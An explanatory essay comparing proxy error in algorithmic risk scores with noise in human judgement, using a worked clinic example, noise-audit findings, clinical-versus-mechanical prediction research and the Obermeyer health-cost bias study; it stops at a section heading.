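# Proxy Error in Automated Decisions and Noise in Human Judgement

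## What is being compared when an algorithm replaces a human decision-maker?

Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies make many decisions that depend on a judgement about one person, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, how ill a patient is or whether a borrower will repay. For about a century, some of them have used an algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a score, for part of that judgement. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board on a list of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1, added up the points and used the total to predict who would break parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares Burgess's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists on the files of 1,000 men. Burgess's predictions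 of success were right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. His predictions of failure were right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more such comparisons and found that the formula seldom did worse than the expert and often did much better. Modern machine-learning models use far more data, but they also use past rates to make a forecast about an individual.

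Part of the advantage of algorithms is consistency. Two judges will often give different answers on the same file, as will one judge on two different days, while a fixed formula returns the same number every time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms "eliminate noise", meaning unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. He argues that this prevents unequal treatment as well as error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, is more guarded, reporting that human predictions sometimes match the algorithms' accuracy and sometimes fall short, and that risk-assessment tools may improve on human decisions by being more consistent.

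The opposing view is that automation moves the error into whatever the designers chose to predict. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) point out that health records measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model trained on them can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment". In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they added that racial bias that arises this way is harder to detect than racial bias from other sources.

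Sunstein grants that discrimination may affect the outcome an algorithm has to predict, and critics of algorithms can accept that a fixed formula gives the same answer for the same inputs. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much error the formula removes and how much the choice of outcome adds back.

### The terms, in one clinic

Suppose a clinic has a limited number of places on a home-nursing programme and wants to give them to the patients with the greatest medical need. Need is the *target*, the outcome or quality that the decision should serve. No instrument measures it directly, so until now nurses have looked at each patient and rated their need from 0 to 100.

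A model cannot learn from need, because nobody has recorded it. The clinic has recorded what each patient's care cost, so the designers train the model to predict cost, converted to the same scale as need. Cost is the *proxy*, the recorded quantity used in place of the target, and the cost in each past patient's file is the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Some patients live far from the hospital and seldom go, so their costs are low for how ill they are, while costs for people who live next door are high. This systematic difference between proxy and target is the *proxy gap*. Adding another 100,000 files of the same kind does not reduce it, because the new files have the same distortion.

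Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the point with height. The average of many measurements with an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men more often and by larger amounts, and a larger sample of profiles does not reduce this error.

*Noise* is variation between judgements of the same case, as when ten nurses rate the same patient and their answers run from 45 to 75. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, as when their ratings are too high on average, or too low for one group of patients. This statistical sense of bias applies whatever the cause of the error. In ordinary speech the word suggests prejudice, and psychologists also use it for the mental habits that cause such errors.

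So the nurse and the model are attempting different tasks. The central criticism in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is that research on human and machine decisions usually scores both against the recorded proxy as if it were the truth, even though people reason about the unrecorded target and models predict the proxy. Substituting a proxy for the target is common in practice. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight influential systems, five of which appear below.

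| System | Target | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US courts) | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years |
| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment, or future salary |
| Navigate (universities) | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn |
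| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as at high risk |

In the Facebook case the label is itself a human judgement, so any bias the assessors share goes straight into what the model learns. (Usage varies in this literature. Wang and colleagues call the target the "construct" and keep the word "target" for the proxy.)

### The error identity

To compare a noisy judge with a consistent but skewed formula, one needs a common unit, and statisticians usually take the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared errors. It splits into two parts. Call the error of one rating e, and write it as b + d, where b is the average error over all ratings and d is the distance of this rating's error from that average. Squaring gives b² + 2bd + d². Averaged over all the ratings, the middle term vanishes, because the deviations d sum to zero. What is left is

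mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The variance is the average of d², and its square root is the standard deviation, called the "spread" below. When all the ratings concern the same case, the spread is the noise. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, the psychologist who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Sunstein and Olivier Sibony, gave the identity as bias squared plus noise squared. He called it "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as bias. He also suspected that noise does more damage than bias in many situations.

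Bias and noise count equally in mean squared error. A team of nurses who all rate every patient exactly 10 points too high has an error of 100, and so does a team whose ratings are right on average but have a spread of 10. Scattered mistakes do not cancel out. In his review of the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Vasant Dhar observes that if two offenders both deserve five years but receive three and seven, the average is right but both sentences are wrong. Bias and noise also add to the error independently, so cutting the spread from 10 to 5 lowers the error by 75 whether the bias is 0 or 20. An organisation can therefore gain by reducing noise before it knows anything about its bias.

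The identity treats a rating 10 points too low the same as one 10 points too high, although a missed patient may end up in an emergency ward and an unneeded visit takes an afternoon. Squaring the errors is also a choice, and it gives one error of 10 the same weight as a hundred errors of 1. Because the measure is an average over everyone, it doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Recht argues that to the person affected, the individual effect matters more than the average effect.

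He also shows how much the scoring rule determines the result in advance. Suppose the outcome is yes or no and predictions are scored by squared error. The best prediction for everyone with the same record is then the rate at which the outcome occurred among them, so statistical rules win such contests almost by definition. If the recorded outcome is a proxy, the winning prediction is therefore the rate of the proxy.

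### The clinic in numbers

Suppose the nurses' ratings average 2 points too high for every kind of patient, and different nurses' ratings of the same patient have a standard deviation of 10 points. The mean squared error of the ratings is then 2² + 10² = 104.

The algorithm gives the same file the same score every time, so its noise is zero. But the files omit things that matter, and this alone makes its errors vary between patients with a spread of 6, which adds 36 to the mean squared error. The proxy is also g points too low for the half of patients who live far away and g points too high for the other half. Both errors square to g², so, with the missing information unrelated to where patients live, the total is 36 + g².

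When g is 3, the algorithm's error is 45, less than half the nurses'. When g is 9, the algorithm is just as consistent, but its error is 117, and the clinic would have done better to keep the nurses. The algorithm's error equals the nurses' when g² is 68, a gap of about 8.2 points.

Its average error does not change either, staying at zero for every value of g, because half the patients are scored g too low and half g too high. An auditor who compared the average score with the average need would find a perfect match, and might prefer the algorithm to the nurses, whose scores are off by 2 points on average. When the identity is applied across all patients, all of the algorithm's error falls under variance, though none of it is noise. The error appears as bias only when someone splits the patients into the right two groups.

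For individual patients the difference is large. If g is 9, patients whose true need is 60 score 51 on average if they live far away and 69 if they live nearby. If the clinic admits anyone scoring above 55 and the remaining errors follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the distant patients get a place, as do nearly all the nearby ones. The nurses would admit about three-quarters of each group, so they would turn away many people who qualify, but living far from the hospital would not make rejection more likely.

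Scoring both against the cost in the clinic's own records would hide all this. The algorithm predicts cost, so its error would be 36 whatever the gap g between cost and need. The nurses rate need, so their error would grow with the gap, as 104 + g², and reach 185 when g is 9. The algorithm would then look more accurate, although at the same gap its error against need is 117 and the nurses' is 104.

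Noise is also much easier to find. Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation can measure it without knowing the right answer, by giving several employees the same case and comparing their answers. To measure g, the clinic needs an independent assessment of need, such as a thorough examination of a sample of patients from each group.

### Goodhart's law, and proxies that were wrong already

So far g has been a fixed number, but a well-known argument holds that using a proxy tends to widen the gap. The argument goes back to a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, where the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed monetary targeting, the policy of steering an economy through the growth of its money supply. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*,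 he later called this a throwaway remark.

The version most people quote came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a number that people have to hit, which in the clinic's terms is the proxy.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had separately reached a similar conclusion. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974, is the usual source for Campbell's law. Under this law, the more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second clause goes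 beyond Goodhart's wording by predicting damage to the activity as well as to the measure. Campbell's example was school tests, which may be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching. Once scores become the aim of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

Writers now use "Goodhart's law" loosely for almost any failure of a metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms under the name. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that were real but depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A proxy that never tracked the target properly is a different problem, and Wang and colleagues list the two as separate flaws. In the best-known medical case, recounted in *Context is all you need*, the proxy was wrong from the start.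 A risk score for millions of patients used health costs to stand in for health needs. Even without anyone gaming it, the score understated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them at the same level of illness.

If the clinic's gap is 9 on the first day, the fault lies in the choice of proxy, and a careful check of sample patients before launch would reveal it. If the gap is 3 on the first day, the algorithm would pass the same check, with an error of 45. But suppose doctors at nearby practices then learn that places go to patients with high costs, and they order more tests for the people they want admitted. If the gap grows to 9, the error rises to 117 and the nurses would again be the better choice, even though the code hasn't changed. Only measuring need again after the algorithm has been in use for a while would reveal this.

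## How much human error is noise, and how does a fixed rule remove it?

The clinic example assumed a spread of 10 points among the nurses. An organisation can measure its actual spread by having many employees judge the same cases independently, which is called a *noise audit*. Kahneman ran one at a large insurance company, where underwriters read the same realistic cases and set a premium for each. He measured their disagreement by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explains in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). If one sets a premium of $7,250 and the other $12,750, the difference is $5,500 and the average is $10,000, so they differ by 55 per cent.

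*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55 per cent between the company's underwriters and 43 per cent between claims adjusters assessing identical claims. The company's executives had expected about 10 per cent, which was also the median guess of 828 senior executives from various industries. One executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the customers lost to high quotes and the losses on low ones. The clinic's nurses are fairly consistent by the same measure. If their ratings follow a bell curve with a spread of 10 around an average of 62, a typical pair differs by about 15 per cent.

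Audits elsewhere have found similar or larger differences. At an investment firm, analysts valued one company from the same accounts, and any two valuations differed by 44 per cent on average, Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. In a study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing sihek, a rare kingfisher. Their best guesses differed by 94 to 151 per cent, depending on the disease, on a measure that cannot exceed 200 per cent.

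An audit works only if people answer independently. Sibony points out that when the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else drifts towards it, so ordinary meetings hide the disagreement. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Dhar expects audits to be harder in justice than in insurance, because it is harder to tell whether two crimes are the same than whether two insurance applications are. An audit also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If every underwriter priced flood risk too low, their premiums could still agree.

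### Level, pattern and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. *Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting differences in how people respond to particular cases, such as a lenient judge who is severe with repeat offenders. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgement of the same case, caused by things like mood or fatigue.

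Suppose four nurses, typical of a large staff, each rate two patients twice, far enough apart to forget their first answers.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Nurse's average | Distance from 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 80, 70 | 44, 34 | 57 | +5 |
| Nurse 2 | 64, 54 | 60, 50 | 57 | +5 |
| Nurse 3 | 58, 68 | 26, 36 | 47 | −5 |
| Nurse 4 | 56, 46 | 38, 48 | 47 | −5 |
| Average | 62 | 42 | 52 | |

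The last column gives the level noise. Every nurse is 5 points above or below the overall average of 52, so the average squared difference is 25.

Stable pattern noise is calculated from the difference between each nurse's average rating for a patient and the rating her general level would predict. Nurse 1 rates patients 5 points high on average, so her expected rating for patient A is 62 + 5 = 67, but her two ratings average 75, which is 8 points higher. By the same calculation, she is 8 points lower than expected on patient B. Nurse 2 differs by 8 points in the opposite directions, and nurses 3 and 4 differ by 6. The squares of these differences are 64, 64, 36 and 36, which average 50.

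The rest is occasion noise. Each nurse's two ratings of a patient lie 5 points either side of their average, a variance of 25. The variances add up to 25 + 50 + 25 = 100, so the overall spread is 10, as in the original example.

If each nurse had rated each patient only once, nobody could have separated stable pattern noise from occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer radiotherapy, therefore uses a two-part version in which pattern noise includes occasion noise: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

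Pattern noise was also the largest source of variation in an audit of scientific ratings. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to biomedical papers on the H1 Connect website, in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. Differences in how experts weighed features such as novelty accounted for 49.5 per cent of the variation, and differences in how severely they rated for 11.5 per cent. The papers and the journals they appeared in accounted for only 7 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the features at random, the share due to weighting fell to 0.6 per cent, so the original figure was not a by-product of a flexible model.

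However, the site's experts choose which papers to recommend, and the lowest rating is "good", so there was little difference in quality to detect. Most of the papers had only one rating, although the pattern held among those with at least two. Ward and colleagues conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias", but they tested only for biases of gender and global affiliation. A preference that all the experts shared, perhaps for fashionable topics, would not have shown up.

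Bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, are also more consistent with themselves than with each other. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The cases were similar, not identical, so some of this disagreement may have been justified. The researchers then set aside the decisions that no simple rule could explain. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending charges reproduced at least 85 per cent of the rest. The rules differed between magistrates, and two of them disagreed in 94 per cent of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger. Much of the noise in this court therefore comes from magistrates following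 fairly steady but different rules.

### Rules against experts

Applying one fixed rule to everyone removes all three kinds of noise, though language models that pick their words partly at random are an exception. Even a partial rule reduces noise. strategy+business reports that variation in sentences fell significantly after a 1984 law gave American federal judges mandatory sentencing ranges. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled.

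A consistent rule can still be inaccurate, as a rule that rated every patient 50 would be. Better evidence for rules comes from studies that compared predictions with what later happened. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 such studies and found that the rule almost always did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, put the average advantage of rules at about 10 per cent. Rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, their advantage was small, absent or reversed, and the main arguments for using them are that they are cheaper and more consistent.

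The differences are larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) pooled 25 samples in which the expert had all the information about applicants that the rule had, and sometimes more. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

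| Outcome | Rule | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The advantage disappeared for two of these outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting, the tendency of a formula to look best on the data that produced it. Job performance was also measured largely by supervisors' ratings, and Sibony says that only about a quarter of the variation in such ratings relates to actual performance. The rule may therefore predict ratings better than it predicts actual performance.

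### Why crude formulas do so well

A rule can beat an expert by being more consistent or by weighing the evidence better. Kuncel and colleagues separate the two with the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues, such as test scores and interview ratings. If the expert has no useful insight beyond those cues, then

expert's accuracy = R × G × S.

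R is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum. G is the correlation between that sum and the expert's usual weighting, and S is the correlation between the usual weighting and the expert's actual judgements. An expert who always applied that weighting would have an S of 1.

The figures for job performance fit this equation if, for example, G and S are both 0.8, since 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.28. Making this expert perfectly consistent, without improving the weights, would raise the accuracy to 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.35, which closes nearly half the gap to the best formula.

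Better weights often add little accuracy. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that a formula can still predict well if it puts all the cues on the same scale and adds them up with equal weight. If two cues are uncorrelated and one should count twice as much as the other, the equal-weight total has a correlation of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the ideal total. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figure rises to 0.98. According to Kuncel and colleagues, a formula loses its predictive power only if a weight has the wrong sign, so that something harmful counts in a person's favour.

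Burgess's list of 21 parole factors was an equal-weight model. Equal weighting matters for the argument about proxies because it needs no label. The designer has to know whether each cue should raise or lower the score, but does not have to train the formula on costs, arrests or any other recorded outcome. The designer can still choose bad cues.

### A model of the expert

*Judgemental bootstrapping* takes the weights from the expert. A designer collects a few hundred of the expert's past judgements, fits a formula that predicts them from the cues and then uses the formula in the expert's place. The formula is fitted without any outcome data, yet it consistently predicts outcomes better than the expert it imitates. Kuncel and colleagues call this result one of the most striking in this research and trace it to a 1970 paper by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. A later model of New York's bail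 judges also outperformed them.

To see why, write a nurse's rating as m + d, where m is what her usual formula gives for that patient and d is her departure from it on the day. Across hundreds of ratings the departures are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they largely cancel out when the designer fits the weights. The fitted model therefore returns m alone. The nurse's error is (m − need) + d. If d has nothing to do with the patient's need, then

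nurse's mean squared error = average of (m − need)² + variance of d.

The model removes the last term and leaves the other unchanged. Patient A's true need is 60, while nurse 1's ratings of A average 75 and vary by 5 points either way. Her mean squared error on A is 15² + 5² = 250. A model that reproduced her habits perfectly would have an error of 225, because it would remove the occasion noise but still rate A 15 points too high. If the clinic used the model for everyone, it would rate every patient according to nurse 1's habits.

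A model fitted to the whole staff's ratings does much better because the nurses' different levels and patterns largely cancel out too, leaving the 2-point bias they all share. The model also can't use information missing from the files, which in the clinic example causes errors with a spread of 6. Its mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40, slightly below the cost-trained algorithm's 45 when the proxy gap is 3, and it does not grow with that gap. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) describes similar "predicted doctor" models as a form of collective wisdom that could guide junior doctors. But because such models are trained on professional opinion, they would reproduce any prejudice shared by the whole profession.

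The choice of model also introduces some arbitrariness. In a college admissions experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two models put 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Each model would give an applicant the same score every time, but most applicants' scores would depend on which model the college picked.

### Averaging several people

The clinic could also reduce noise by averaging the ratings of several nurses. If four nurses rate a patient independently, the variance of their total is 400. Dividing the total by four divides its variance by sixteen, which leaves 25. The shared bias does not change, so the mean squared error falls from 104 to 4 + 25 = 29. That is below the algorithm's 45, and it doesn't require using cost as a stand-in for need. Three nurses would also beat the algorithm, with an error of about 37, but two would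 not, at 54. Averaging four runs of the algorithm would not reduce its error, because it makes the same error each time.

The drawback is that this takes four times as much of nurses' time, while an extra run of an algorithm costs almost nothing. Sibony accepts that reducing noise is not always worth the money, but he would spend it on a decision such as how much to offer for a company.

The nurses must also work separately. If the correlation between any two nurses' errors is r, the noise left after averaging four ratings is 25 × (1 + 3r), and the advantage over the algorithm disappears once r passes about 0.21. Discussing the case first can easily raise r that far. Dhar notes that the first speaker may sway the group and that groups looking at the same case can reach very different judgements. Discussion also doesn't reliably produce agreement. When the kingfisher experts made a second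 round of estimates under a procedure that included discussion, their disagreement grew on nine of the 20 quantities, shrank on seven and stayed the same on four.

Some remedies need neither extra nurses nor a formula. *(De)Noise* (2024) lists three interventions, from strongest to weakest: replacing people with algorithms, giving them algorithmic aids, and having them all gather and combine information in the same way. Sibony also recommends comparing the people being judged with each other instead of scoring them on an absolute scale. In the clinic, correcting each nurse's ratings for her usual level would remove 25 of the 104 points of error.

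### When the variation means something

All this assumes that a nurse's departures from the formula are mistakes, but she may have noticed that a patient can no longer climb the stairs, which isn't in the file. Suppose that, on average, a fraction k of a departure of size d reflects real need. Following the nurse then leaves an error of (1 − k) × d from this source, and ignoring her leaves an error of k × d. Her departures improve on the formula only when k is more than a half.

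In the clinic, the information that nurses see but the files omit has a variance of 36, and the nurses' noise has a variance of 100, so k is 36/136, or about a quarter. A single nurse has information that the staff model lacks, but her rating is so noisy that the clinic does better to ignore it, since the model's error is 40 and hers is 104. Averaging four nurses' ratings keeps their private information and cuts the noise to 25. This raises k to 36/61, or 59 per cent, and lowers the error to 29, below the model's.

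Real experts do have such information. Manchanda and colleagues found that no good simple rule could explain between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate. They checked a sample of these against the hearing records and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. The sampled decisions looked like noise in the data but had reasons behind them, though the researchers did not test whether those reasons led to better decisions.

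Studies that do check outcomes are less favourable to the experts. According to Kuncel and colleagues, experts usually add little or no predictive value beyond a weighted sum of the cues. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reports a medical test that grouped patients whom the algorithm could not tell apart and checked whether doctors' judgements improved the predictions within each group. Across 724 patients, the mean squared error was 0.136 with the doctors' judgements and 0.144 without them, a difference too small to rule out chance. The judgements may still have helped for some kinds of patient. On this evidence, experts often have private information, but a single expert usually uses it too erratically to improve the average prediction.

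Differences in values are harder to deal with. If nurse 1 gives priority to patients in pain and nurse 2 to those who live alone, neither has made a factual mistake. Sibony answers that noise means *unwanted* variability, and that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, they cannot both be right, so the variation is plainly unwanted. *Signal failure*, a review of *Noise* in the magazine Prospect, objects that sentencing is different because no true sentence exists. The reviewer quotes the book's admission that its error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", and asks how variation in sentences can then count as error.

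The reviewer reports that the authors still recommend averaging people's best guesses. They also consider seven objections to reducing noise, including its expense and the loss of individual discretion, and conclude that reducing it remains worthwhile and even urgent. Their case for consistent sentencing is strongest as an argument about fairness. A defendant can reasonably complain that the sentence depended on which judge was free that day, whether or not a correct sentence exists. But that argument supports any consistent rule, even a harsh one, and gives no reason to think the rule is more accurate.

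Prospect also argues that when errors in one direction do much more harm, it may be safer for people to disagree than for all of them to settle on the same wrong answer. This is true only for some kinds of harm. If each further point of error does at least as much harm as the one before, moving everyone to the average answer never increases the average harm, even when errors in one direction are much worse. Moving everyone to the average can increase it when the harm comes all at once, past a threshold. For example, if every engineer sets a lift's maximum load slightly too high, every lift is dangerous, but if their estimates vary, some of the lifts are safe.

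When the nurses disagree about what counts as need, the clinic's managers have to define it themselves. Averaging the nurses' ratings would mix their priorities in proportions nobody chose, and a formula would apply its designer's priorities to every patient.

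## What goes wrong when the recorded outcome is not the one that matters?

Many American health systems define a patient's need as what the patient will cost next year, a measure their accounts already contain. They run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can seldom examine them, because the companies that sell them keep the details secret. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to study one, the score mentioned earlier that understated Black patients' needs, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to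 predict and the patients' later health records.

### The health-cost study

The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether each would benefit.

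The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among those in the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found almost no racial bias.

Health, however, differed between Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The count included only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond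 to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list several likely causes, such as poor transport, jobs that are hard to leave for an appointment, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. They conclude that, whatever the causes, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

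A simulation estimated the effect on who was selected for extra help. It replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual conditions in the forecast year, which nobody could have known in advance, so it doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation also made swaps in only one direction, so very ill White patients below the cut-off never moved up. The researchers' experiments with real models give a better idea of what the hospital could have done.

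### Changing the label

They trained three new models in the same way on the same data, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using records held back from training.

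| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients who were ill and expensive, so a hospital looking only at overall performance could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Switching to chronic conditions is a drawback if the programme exists to save money, because the selected patients then account for 12.1 per cent of costs instead of 16.5 per cent. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, which is a reason to use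 one of the other two labels instead of total cost.

The researchers then approached the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the system alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is a large effect for a change of one variable, although the test was a fairly easy one. It counted chronic conditions, and the new index was itself partly a prediction of health. Laboratory results would have been a more independent check. (Other researchers have since reanalysed the health-cost data with fewer predictors, which is another possible repair.)

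Doctors also had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the score's errors, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled (1.3 per cent of the sample), 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 per cent, so the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted illness.

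The doctors did not pick sicker patients in general either. The patients who enrolled accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4 per cent for the random selection and 6.4 per cent for the selection by predicted illness. This is not a clean test of medical judgement, because enrolment also depended on things like which practice a patient attended, and the doctors started from patients the score had already flagged. Still, in this hospital a different label would have done far more than the doctors' discretion to get sicker patients enrolled.

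### Earlier decisions inside the label

A hospital bill depends on what doctors ordered as well as on how ill the patient was. In their 2017 paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer use stroke to show that a diagnosis used as a label has the same problem. A stroke is a biological event in the brain, but it appears in the records only if it causes symptoms that make the patient seek care, a doctor orders a test, and somebody concludes from the result that it was a stroke. A model trained on the records therefore predicts partly who has strokes and partly who uses a lot of health care.

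Leaving aside false diagnoses, the relationship is

recorded rate = true rate × share who seek care × share of those whom doctors test × share of those whom doctors diagnose.

Suppose two groups both have 10 strokes per 1,000 people. In the first, 90 per cent of stroke patients seek care, 90 per cent of those get a test, and doctors read 90 per cent of the tests correctly, so 7.3 strokes per 1,000 reach the records. In the second, doctors read the tests equally well, but only 70 per cent of stroke patients seek care and only 70 per cent of those get a test. These modest differences multiply, and the records contain only 4.4 strokes per 1,000. A model that predicted recorded strokes perfectly would put the second group's risk at 60 per cent of the first's, although the true risks are the same.

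*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that emergency departments in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that doctors testing for heart attacks test both too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Financial incentives can't easily explain this, because a reward for testing should lead doctors to test everyone more. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, the records would tend to miss heart attacks in people with less typical symptoms, and a model trained on diagnoses would underestimate their risk.

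Some of the error that automation seems to move into the proxy therefore comes from earlier human decisions. Suppose three doctors treat equal numbers of patients who live far from the hospital. One orders the right amount of care for them, while the others order 6 and 12 points too little on the clinic's scale. The mean squared error of their orders is (0 + 36 + 144) / 3 = 60, of which 36 is squared bias and 24 is variation between doctors. A model trained on the pooled bills, without the doctors' names, learns the average shortfall of 6 points and applies it to every distant patient, so its mean squared error from this source is 36. Like the formulas fitted to experts' ratings, the model keeps the average bias and removes the variation between people.

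The algorithm can carry the remaining 36 points, which it did not create, into a decision they did not affect before. The doctors' habits originally determined how many tests and referrals distant patients got. Once the clinic uses predicted cost to fill its home-nursing programme, patients who received too little care last year also get less help at home this year.

Other parts of a proxy gap do not come from anyone's misjudgement. If a patient skips an appointment because the bus takes two hours, the cost data will be just as misleading.

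### Construct validity and five ways to lose it

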